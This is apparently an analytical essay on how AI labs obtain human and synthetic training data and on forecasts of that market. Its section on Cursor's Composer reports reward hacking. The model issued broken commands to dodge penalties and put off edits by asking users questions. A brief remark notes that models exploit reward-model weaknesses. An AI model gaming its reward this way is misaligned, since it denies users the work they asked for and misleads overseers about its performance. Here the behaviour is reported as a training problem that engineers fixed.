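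Office work is a useful test case because developers have trained models for it both with and without vendors. NVIDIA used tasks from a vendor, AfterQuery, and had a strong model produce the example solutions. After this and other training, Nemotron's score on GDPval, a test of professional work, rose from 28.9 to 46.7. The gain reflects the vendor's tasks, the strong model's solutions and NVIDIA's training method together, so the contribution of the tasks alone is unclear. The Abu Dhabi institute instead generated office tasks from about 115,000 public documents and from files in code repositories. It described the variety of real work in long documents and used a random sampler to choose among options that a model proposed, so that the tasks would not become too alike.

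Both efforts still depended on GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations that OpenAI created with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. The institute covered all 44 occupations and added others, and NVIDIA chose tasks that resembled those in the test. A fairly small amount of expert work thus shaped training at two other organisations, which increases human experts' influence but not necessarily their income.

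Judgements of style still draw on people too. Z.ai had experts write training answers for GLM-5, because models trained only on model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic. NVIDIA relied more on its reward model. An earlier model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), was trained with a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For Ultra, NVIDIA built a larger one on its own model and trained it on more data, because more capable models had become better at exploiting a reward model's weaknesses. NVIDIA does not report how many human ratings it used in this training.

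### What closed labs do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about their training, so the best descriptions often come from outsiders. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis expected that leading labs were building coding environments automatically, much as the open projects were. It also reported that people still wrote most of the rubrics labs used, though some start-ups were trying to have models write them and SemiAnalysis expected this to improve. If both points were right, people no longer wrote most coding environments, but labs still needed them in fields that rely on rubrics.

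SemiAnalysis also argues that post-training produced most of OpenAI's progress over about 18 months. In its account, OpenAI used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. That is good news for vendors, which mainly serve post-training, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from human data, because OpenAI was also spending much more on computing for RL.

Contractors for OpenAI work on a private platform called Feather, according to SemiAnalysis. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched. This suggests that closed labs used a lot of human work early in 2026, but much of the account is SemiAnalysis's own estimate, and the figures may have changed in the eleven months since. OpenAI's more recent training summary for GPT-6 Astra confirms that vendors were still creating data in September.

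### Gaps in the published record

Open recipes probably understate how much developers rely on vendors. A developer that promises to release all its training data cannot easily use tasks that a vendor sold on condition of secrecy. The Abu Dhabi institute has released its pre-training datasets and software to regenerate much of its later data, so it had good reason to prefer public files and open models. Companies that buy the most expensive private data have the least reason to describe it. NVIDIA names AfterQuery but does not give the number of tasks or the price when it describes the office training, and Z.ai does not say how many questions its vendors helped to write.

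Developers also use the word "synthetic" for very different material. In one K2-Horizon dataset, a model read 21 million pull requests and wrote the thoughts that a programmer might have had before each change. All the code in the resulting 14.6 million documents came from the original projects. Labeling the whole dataset either synthetic or human would hide part of the work that went into it. The totals in these reports can therefore shift by trillions of tokens depending on what a developer counts as synthetic.

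It can be hard to tell how much data even an open recipe uses. *Alignment Pretraining* gives 150,000 preference pairs for its copy of the Olmo 3 recipe. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 pairs and describes them as 80% of the original dataset, which implies a total of about 261,000. The counts probably differ because Olmo 3 has separate preference datasets for its reasoning and chat versions.

These developers' accounts of their training data and evaluations do not give the number of hours that people worked. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) thanks Dolly Deng and other testers for feedback on the models, and states that DeepSeek's model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 350 of 527 comparisons of written reports. The counts alone do not show whether people or models judged the comparisons, or how long the judging took.

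Research papers occasionally give a better record. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well models apply rubrics to long coding and research tasks. Checking the models against human judgement took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly $24,500 at $49 an hour. Two sets of human labels agreed on 90% of the criteria. Inspecting each of the Abu Dhabi institute's 38,000 coding environments for 15 minutes would have taken 9,500 hours and cost about $466,000 at the same hourly rate. That is around 6% of the lowest estimate for buying the tasks from a vendor.

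## Deployed systems that learn from use

Most published training recipes end when the developer releases the model. People then use it for real work, keep or discard what it produces, and tell it what it got wrong. A lab that can train on those reactions gets human judgement from its customers, including some it might otherwise have bought.

### From a user's reaction to a new model

Learning in deployment usually runs as a loop.

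1. The product records what the model did and how the user responded.
2. Software turns the response into a training signal. An accepted edit might earn a positive reward and a complaint a negative one. A correction is more useful because it also contains the right answer.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The developer tests the new version on fixed tasks to catch anything that got worse.
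5. The developer releases the new version, and its sessions supply the data for the next round.

Most chatbots that seem to remember a user look up saved information instead of updating their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude, for example, stores information from past chats in a separate database while its weights stay frozen. A note that a customer prefers metric units helps only that customer, and deleting it undoes the effect, whereas a change to the weights affects everyone who uses that version, and a single lesson is hard to find and delete.

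Arjun Karanam suggested how a deployed model should handle different kinds of lessons in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a talk at an investor event. Karanam co-founded Trajectory, a start-up that sells tools for learning in deployment. If a company has left the stock exchange, the model should look that up. If one user dislikes a feature, that belongs in the model's notes. But if the model keeps misusing a tool whoever the user is, training should change its weights.

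Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that more than 20 start-ups have businesses that depend on some form of learning from use. It predicts that notes and revised instructions will spread first, because a person can read, approve and reverse them.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, is the best-documented case of learning in the weights. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, for $60 billion according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). The product was recently renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but its research posts use the old name.

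Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained the model using data on which suggestions people accepted.

Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. That is 0.15 when the chance is 40% and −0.15 when it is 10%, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

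This kind of RL needs data from the version of the model being trained, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next one. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before, and the improvement came from leaving out unwanted ones. If users had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 28%.

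Buying this many judgements would cost $400,000 a day if only a tenth of the requests led to a visible suggestion and raters charged one cent per suggestion. But a hired rater could not do the job well, because only the programmer knows what the next edit should be. Tab's data therefore mostly adds to what labs buy from vendors rather than replacing it.

### Learning from whole coding sessions

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for a user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated environment can reproduce the computer fairly well but not the user. Training on real sessions avoids simulating the user.

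| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Suggests the next edit | Carries out coding tasks |
| Signals from users | Accepted and rejected suggestions | For example, whether an edit stays in the code, and whether the user sends an unhappy follow-up |
| Time for one cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Measured change | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stayed, up 2.28%; unhappy follow-ups, down 3.13%; waiting time, down 10.3% |

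Composer's gains in quality are small, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how many updates produced them. Small gains could add up if they continued, because Cursor can release a new version several times a day. But the two quality measures resemble the signals used in training, so part of the gain may come from the model fitting those measures more closely.

Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was dropping. Jackson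 and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, since people who want working code will complain, but in the second case Cursor's staff had to notice the pattern.

Cursor has unusually rich data from users, but it has kept spending on constructed RL tasks and environments, which it relies on its own engineers and agents to make. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers and agents work together. The training also included difficult RL problems, for which engineers specified the problem and how to verify a solution, and groups of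 agents built the environment. *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes that model's improvement to a larger base model and a longer RL run on problems that take many hours.

Other deployments are less well documented. *RL in Real Life*, by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition, which helped build APEX-SWE, as another early user of RL on accepted suggestions. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a slower process. A small group of users tried an unfinished model that tended to overthink and check its work too often, and their feedback guided further tuning. Most of these deployments are coding products because such products have many users, and programmers usually find out quickly whether a change works.

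### The case that labs waste their best data

Dwarkesh Patel argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models could learn things from use that RL environments cannot teach them. RL needs tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times under identical conditions, which Patel calls "grindable". Buying something from a website is easy to verify, but a thousand agents cannot practise on Amazon's real checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build a copy of the site, and coding models may soon do this cheaply, but nobody can build a faithful copy of an election, a court case or a new business. Each allows only one attempt, the conditions change, and the result may come months or years later.

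Some knowledge also becomes available only when a model is in use, such as how an organisation's teams work together, what people ask the model to do, and which mistakes it makes. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who does one case study after another but may never take an internship. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model.

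Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic fit that range, with about 40% of its 2025 computing used to serve users. The share was far lower at MiniMax (about 21%) and Z.ai (about 5%). But "throwing away" the data is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic may already train on conversations if users' settings allow it, and Grok 4.5 was trained on records of real work on a huge scale. Tab succeeded because it learned the same thing from all its users, but labs mostly fail to capture the knowledge specific to each customer, and Patel acknowledges that current training methods need far too much data to learn it.

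### Learning to work without the notes

A model can learn quickly within a session by using the documents and corrections in its *context*, the text it can take into account at one time. *On-policy self-distillation* is meant to move this learning into the model's weights. It resembles the distillation that NVIDIA and others used, except that the teacher and the student are the same model, and only the teacher has the extra context. Suppose a model has spent a week at a firm that records refunds as negative sales, unlike most firms it has read about. The teacher would have the week's documents and corrections in its context, and the student would be trained to match the teacher's output without them.

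1. By the end of the week, the model's context contains the firm's accounts and several corrections from its staff, and the model records refunds correctly.
2. A copy without that context, the student, attempts a similar task and writes its own answer, token by token.
3. The copy that still has the context, the teacher, reads the student's answer and calculates how probable it would have considered each possible token.
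4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. After enough tasks, the student records refunds the firm's way without having the week's documents in its context.

The method is called "on-policy" because the teacher scores the student's own attempts. For example, if the student has to name an account, it might give a probability of 60% to "expenses", 30% to "sales" and 10% to everything else, while the teacher gives 2%, 90% and 8%. One common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies the student's probability for each option by the natural logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, then adds the results. Here it is 1.73. If training moves the student to 10%, 82% and 8%, the divergence falls to about 0.08, and it would be zero if the probabilities matched exactly. For most tokens they already match, so training on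 those tokens barely changes the weights.

Self-distillation gives feedback on every token and needs no verifier. Ordinary RL may give one reward after hundreds of thousands of tokens, and TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) points out that a model penalised this way may change behaviour that was fine. Self-distillation also avoids a problem with training the model to predict the transcript of its week, which would teach it to reproduce everything that happened, useful or not.

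The method works less well when the student makes a mistake early, because the rest of the answer builds on that mistake and the teacher's comments on later tokens are of little use. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards. A harder problem is that the teacher relies on the information it was given. If the firm's staff were wrong about refunds, training would pass on their error, and the procedure would not catch it without a verifier.

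Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows that a version of the method works in a commercial model. In Cursor's example, a model calls a tool that does not exist, and this one error among hundreds of correct calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder listing the available tools just before the error, which makes the right call more probable, and then trains the model to respond the same way without it. Cursor also used the method on coding style and communication. But it wrote short hints for known faults and used them before release. Turning a week of work at one firm into a lasting skill is much harder. Cursor also does not report how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from the hints.

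Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of situations it has encountered and practises in them. The precedent is EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari games. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person with the same amount of practice, because it played dozens of simulated moves in its own model of the game for each real one. A language model could similarly write RL environments for the work it sees at one company and train on them overnight.

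That would extend the self-play experiments from mathematics and code to office work, where a simulation is much harder to check. In an Atari game, the next frame shows whether a prediction was wrong. But when a model simulates a negotiation with a supplier, it also writes the supplier's replies, so practice may only make it better at dealing with the supplier it imagined. Real sessions could correct the simulation, but that would again require real data.

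### Why learning from each customer is hard

Cursor's figures give an idea of how much data a weak signal needs. Suppose users send an unhappy follow-up in 10% of sessions, and an update reduces this by 3.13%, to about 9.7%. Detecting that change reliably would take roughly 140,000 sessions with the old model and as many with the new one. A firm with 100 employees who each ran 20 sessions a day would need about 140 working days to collect them. Cursor can do so quickly, but the developer would probably have replaced the model before the firm finished. Self-distillation might need far fewer sessions, because it learns from users' corrections, which carry more information than a count of unhappy follow-ups. So far, though, the clearest successes have pooled data from enormous numbers of people.

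Pooling customers' data makes companies worry again about helping their competitors, while a separate model for each customer would have little data to learn from. Karanam described a compromise in which a developer studies the statistical pattern of a customer's data, generates synthetic data that follows it, and trains on that. The rare and surprising details in the original data are probably both the most valuable and the most likely to be missing from the synthetic data.

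Customers can easily lose trust as well. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a researcher found SpaceXAI's own coding assistant sending entire code repositories to company storage, far more than it seemed to need. This happened in July, before Cursor took over the assistant's name. SpaceXAI said it would delete the data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers at Cursor noticed a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent. An investigation does not establish that any confidential data was misused, but such reports give customers a reason to refuse permission, especially those with the most valuable records and the most to lose, such as banks and law firms.

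Users' reactions can mislead as well. Karanam called thumbs-up ratings "incredibly noisy", because programmers tend to accept everything an agent does and discover several changes later that something broke. Edits, undone changes and repeated attempts are better evidence. Paid ratings can mislead too, but a lab can instruct and replace its raters. Users have no obligation to answer carefully, and some may be trying to do harm. Transformer warned that people could make a model racist if it learned from every reaction.

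Training a model on something new may also overwrite what it learned before, because neural networks store knowledge across many shared weights. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers reduce it by mixing old data with new. Some train a small set of extra weights and leave the main model unchanged, which works for modest adjustments but not for teaching the model a whole new profession. Google tested a different design, Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just reduces forgetting a little.

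Forgetting matters less in a product that does one job. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped train Composer, explain that a model's weights have limited capacity and that Composer uses all of it for software engineering. A general chatbot would be a worse product if it lost medical knowledge while learning to code.

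Delayed results are difficult for all of these methods. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and update its weights if the feedback is positive. A week is far too short to judge a contract that a dispute may not test for years. At Composer's fastest pace, Cursor would release about 8,800 versions in five years, so the outcome would be feedback on a model replaced long before. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to give rarer but clearer feedback, since the user judges a finished piece of work. That helps when the work takes an afternoon, but for contracts a lab would still need lawyers' predictions.

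### Longer contexts instead of new weights

Deployed models may not need to update their weights to learn from use. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. A model that could keep six months of work in its context could use all of it without any training. It could also write notes and detailed documents for itself and look them up later. An assistant that saved 2,000 tokens of notes a day would take 250 working days to fill half of a one-million-token context, and by then a newer model could condense the notes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects that larger versions of current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

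One of Patel's objections is about memory. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. That is more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights occupy, and all users share the weights while each needs a separate context. Newer designs compress this data and need less memory. Patel also objects that notes cannot pass on a skill. If a student tried the saxophone for the first time and wrote down what went wrong, another beginner who read the notes would still not be able to play.

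The analogy is more persuasive for some work than for other work. Most of what an assistant needs to know about a particular firm is facts and preferences, such as how it records refunds. Notes handle these well, and they are private to the firm and easy to correct. Judgement that an expert cannot put into words would be harder to capture in notes, and changing the weights may matter most there.

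Long contexts would affect vendors differently from learning in the weights, because models have to learn to use a context well. Patel cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that performance may fall when a lab trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Labs would therefore want tasks that last for days or weeks, with notes to keep and instructions that change, and vendors could sell these until models had learned the general skill.

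### What vendors would lose and what they could still sell

If learning in deployment worked well, a lawyer who corrected a model's draft at a law firm would do roughly what Mercor pays lawyers $70 to $80 an hour to do. The firm would pay the lawyer's salary and pay the lab for the product.

How much purchased training data user corrections could replace depends on how many of them are useful. If 100,000 lawyers each let a lab use one correction a week for 50 weeks, the lab would have five million corrections. Most would fix small mistakes or repeat other corrections. If one in a hundred improved the model as much as a task bought for $500, together they would be equivalent to $25 million of purchased tasks. Preference ratings on everyday questions would be easier to replace, so general raters would probably lose work before specialists did.

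Customers may not give this data away for long. A bank with valuable records could ask for a discount or a share of the benefit. Labs would then be paying for human input again, although the money would go to employers. Owners of popular products may gain the most. SpaceX paid three times Mercor's latest valuation for Cursor, though it also acquired Cursor's customers, staff and revenue.

The clearest remaining job for paid experts is testing the updates. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, pointed out at Davos that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year. If one update in 20 did harm and the tests caught 90% of the harmful ones, about nine harmful updates a year would still reach users. No panel of physicians could review each version, so the tests would have to run automatically, but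 people would still have to write them and replace those that have become too easy or ended up in training data.

This would support a smaller business than the present one. Suppose a lab kept 2,000 private test tasks in each of 20 professions, paid $500 for each task, and replaced a quarter of them every month. The first year would cost $80 million. If five labs did the same, vendors would share $400 million, about a third of Mercor's annualised revenue for the first half of 2026. Medical or legal tests might cost more because they could need several experts per task, but a lab could reduce its costs by hiring some experts directly.

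Vendors might also help other companies train models on those companies' own work. Greylock describes companies that build the whole system themselves, use a general training platform, or hire a specialist to help design environments and rewards. Mercor's plan to sell its methods to large companies fits the third approach. This service would compete with software such as Trajectory's, which Karanam presented as a way for companies to do the work without consultants.

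Learning from use also requires a model good enough for people to use. Karanam observed that users who see a model fail at a task tend to stop asking it to do that task, so the lab gets no more data on the work where the model is weak. In Patel's account, training on prepared tasks makes a model competent enough to start learning in the real world. Labs may therefore keep buying expert data to enter each new field, then buy much less once customers there are correcting the model every day.

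## Forecasts and how they have fared

Labs, vendors and analysts have all forecast spending on training data, and some forecasts are now old enough to check. OpenAI's are the most informative because it buys a lot of data and knows its own plans.

### OpenAI's reversal

In 2024, OpenAI expected its data costs to fall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts them at $500 million "this year", tapering to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. "This year" was almost certainly 2024, although PC Gamer presented the projections as new. They match those that Weinberg (2024) reported on October 9, 2024, in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. PC Gamer also puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion, which is far below the actual $13.1 billion but close to the $3.7 billion that Li (2024), in *OpenAI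 Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026*, gives as expected revenue for 2024.

OpenAI later expected these costs to rise instead. According to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which summarises a 2025 report by The Information, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. The earlier forecast had data costs falling from $500 million in 2024 to $200 million in 2030, which implies about $430 million in 2025 if they fell by the same percentage each year. The new plan was more than twice the 2025 figure and 40 times the 2030 figure.

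The two forecasts may cover different things. "Data costs" could include licences for existing text, and The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* notes that OpenAI had signed many deals with media companies. OpenAI might have expected to pay less for licences without expecting to need fewer experts. But a total data budget of $200 million would have left little money for experts, so OpenAI evidently did not foresee how much it would soon want to spend on them.

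The most likely reason for the reversal is the growth of RL. OpenAI had only just released o1, its first reasoning model, when Weinberg's report appeared. A year later, labs were paying experts to build tasks in copies of office software. A new training method had created demand for human work that one of the largest buyers had not predicted. Another new method could reduce demand just as unexpectedly, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

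OpenAI also underestimated other costs.

| $ billions | Forecast in October 2024 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 11.6 | 13.1 (actual) |
| Model training in 2026 | About 10 | 32 (forecast in early 2026) |
| Data in 2025 | About 0.43, if the fall was steady | About 1 (planned in 2025) |
| Data around 2030 | 0.2 | 8 (planned in 2025) |

Some of the increase in planned data spending reflects a much larger budget. OpenAI's revenue and cash burn for 2025 add up to about $21 billion, so the $1 billion for experts and environments was roughly 5% of its spending. The later projections in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* imply revenue of about $280 billion and spending of about $240 billion in 2030, so the $8 billion would be about 3%. Under the 2024 projections, data would have been about 0.2% of spending by 2029. Even in OpenAI's higher forecast,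 the share of its budget that goes to experts and environments falls, while the amount grows eightfold.

Long-range forecasts like these change quickly. Between early 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI raised its forecast of how much cash it would burn in 2028 from about $11 billion to $85 billion, but still forecast a positive cash flow of about $40 billion in 2030. Because the 2030 figure barely moved despite that change, it looks more like a target than a prediction. The $8 billion for data may be firmer, since investors have less reason to care about it, but it is still a plan for five years ahead.

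People who write tasks may not receive all the money that labs spend on human-curated data. According to ForkLog, a senior OpenAI executive privately expected "the entire economy" to become an "RL machine". ForkLog takes this to mean that models would learn from recordings of professionals at work. Ooak already licenses such records from the companies that own them.

### Running out of text, and synthetic data taking over

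In 2024, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, included a forecast that high-quality language data would probably run out "sometime this year", according to a summary by Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information. Palazzolo also saw evidence that the problem was less serious than the forecast suggested.

Developers did not run out of text. Z.ai has since trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. That is still less than 3% of the quadrillion tokens that Schaeffer and colleagues give as the total supply of text. The forecast was about high-quality text, a smaller and vaguer category. The Abu Dhabi institute's decision to generate so much of K2-Horizon's training text is consistent with a shortage of some kinds of text. But models kept improving, partly because labs found other things to train on.

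Even a severe shortage of text would have done little for data vendors. At 1,000 words an hour, or about 1,300 tokens, people would need about 770 million hours to write a trillion tokens, which would cost $15 billion at $20 an hour. GLM-5 used more than 28 trillion. A lab that ran out of text would have had to generate more or learn to use less.

Gartner's 2022 projection that machines could produce most new training data by 2030 has fared better. Some developers may already have reached that point by token count, since models probably wrote more than half of K2-Horizon's pre-training text. Others have not; Z.ai, for example, filtered synthetic text out of GLM-5's maths and science data.

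However, a lab could generate nearly all its training tokens and still spend most of its data budget on people. At the estimated cost of Hugging Face's rewriting, ten trillion synthetic tokens would cost about $900,000, as much as 1,800 expert tasks at $500 each.

NVIDIA's spending fits this pattern. 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA relies heavily on synthetic data to train its Nemotron models, yet paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for data from experts in law, finance and science. At $500 a task, even $20 million would buy 40,000 tasks. NVIDIA also buys from Turing and Scale AI, has its own data team, and collects records of developers using Nemotron through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The Mercor purchases may not be typical, because NVIDIA was negotiating to invest in Mercor at the time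 and stood to gain from its growth. Still, they show that a developer can rely heavily on synthetic data and also increase its spending on experts.

### Mercor's forecast against Slator's

Mercor has given investors a very optimistic forecast of nearly $69 billion in revenue in 2030, according to 新浪财经's *文件显示：Mercor的高速增长依赖头部AI企业* (2026). Less than a third would come from foundation-model companies, and 57% from members of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies. Mercor projected that Global 2000 companies and AI start-ups together would bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028.

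Slator, a research firm that follows the language industry, expects much slower growth. Its *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* puts the outside market for AI data at $9.3 billion in 2026, counting what labs, product developers, governments and other companies pay outside suppliers for datasets, data services, specialised platforms and licences. Slator expects this market to grow by 18% a year, to about $21.5 billion in 2031, which implies about $18 billion in 2030.

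| Forecast for 2030 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Slator: all outside spending on AI data | About 18 |
| Mercor: revenue from foundation-model companies | Just under 23 |
| Mercor: revenue from Global 2000 companies | About 39 |
| Mercor: revenue from AI start-ups | At least 7 |

The two forecasts can hardly both be right. Some of Mercor's forecast $39 billion in sales to large companies, such as help with adapting a model, might fall outside Slator's definition, but Mercor's revenue from foundation-model companies alone would still exceed Slator's entire market. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects a gross margin of 56% in 2030, which would leave it with about $39 billion after direct costs, also more than Slator's total.

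Both forecasters have a financial interest in predicting growth. Mercor gave its figures to potential investors while it was seeking a $20 billion valuation. When Mercor announced the funding in November, Foody wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Slator used its estimate to promote a report on the industry, so it benefits if readers think the market is large and growing. It has less reason than Mercor, though, to exaggerate any one company's prospects.

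Despite the falling share, Mercor's forecast requires foundation-model companies to pay it almost $23 billion, about 20 times their annualised rate for the first half of 2026. That is nearly three times what OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2030, and OpenAI also buys from Mercor's rivals.

The forecast for other customers is even more ambitious. To meet it, the 2,000 largest companies would have to pay Mercor an average of about $20 million each in 2030, or nearly $100 million each if only one in five were customers. Such large payments are harder to explain if, as Foody argues, a company can adapt an open model with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier".

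Foody expects an unusual economy, reasoning that GDP growth would reach double digits, nearly three times the usual rate, if Mercor's ratio of inference spending to salaries spread to other companies. Companies in such an economy could afford Mercor's services. But the ratio measures spending on AI models, and most of that money would go to labs and cloud providers. Spending on experts might not rise in step.

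Mercor's past growth gives some support to its optimism. The Information reports that its gross revenue was $10 million two years ago. But growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and Mercor's own near-term target implies a slowdown. It expected annualised revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, a pace that would roughly double revenue in a year. To reach $69 billion in 2030 from there, revenue would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 every year, so growth would have to speed up again.

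Slator's forecast, published in March 2026, looks too low in the short run. According to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, Foody said Mercor's annualised revenue had doubled in four months to more than $2 billion. If Mercor meets its December target, its 2026 revenue will be about $1.8 billion. Even if it then stopped growing, its 2027 revenue would be $2.8 billion, which is $1 billion more. Under Slator's forecast, the entire market would grow by only about $1.7 billion that year.

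The most likely outcome is somewhere between the two forecasts. Even if Mercor's is right, not all of the money would go to workers. The company expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains nearly all of its direct cost, they would receive about $44 of every $100 that customers spend in 2030, down from $67 in the second quarter of 2026.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

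Each forecast implies a rough path to 2030, assuming steady growth or decline. Results far from that path by the end of 2027 would count against the forecast.

| Forecast | What it implies for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: data costs fall to $200 million a year | About $320 million | OpenAI spends more than $500 million |
| OpenAI, 2025: $8 billion on experts and environments in 2030 | About $2.3 billion | OpenAI spends no more than the $1 billion it planned for 2025 |
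| Mercor: $69 billion in 2030, mostly from other companies | About $7 billion in annualised revenue by December, at least a third of it from customers other than foundation-model companies | Those other customers pay Mercor less than $1 billion a year |
| Slator: 18% annual growth | About $11 billion in outside spending | The few largest vendors alone earn more than $11 billion |

OpenAI's 2024 forecast has in effect already failed, unless its spending on experts drops sharply. The test for Mercor uses dollars rather than share of revenue, because the share from customers other than the labs could also rise if the labs stopped buying. Those customers paid Mercor only about $55 million in the first half of 2026, so reaching even the $1 billion threshold would require roughly nine times that rate. Missing the threshold would suggest that Mercor cannot easily replace the labs as customers, but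 it would not show that the labs need less human data.

Slator's forecast will be the hardest to check, because several large vendors don't publish accounts and adding up vendors' revenue counts some money twice. A total slightly above $11 billion would prove little, but these problems would be unlikely to explain a total of $15 billion.

In 2025 ForkLog, using figures from the vendor Labelbox, reported that top experts' rates should rise to between $150 and $250 an hour within 18 months, or by about spring 2027. At the time, only about 20% of Labelbox's contractors earned more than $90 an hour. Recruiters have since advertised $400 an hour to some lawyers, so the forecast was reasonable for the very top of the market. But vendors like Labelbox benefit when customers expect expert time to become expensive, and a few specialists' rates are weak evidence about total spending.

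Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model could learn from a week of work alongside someone. Such a model would be a more serious challenge for every vendor than a change in hourly rates.
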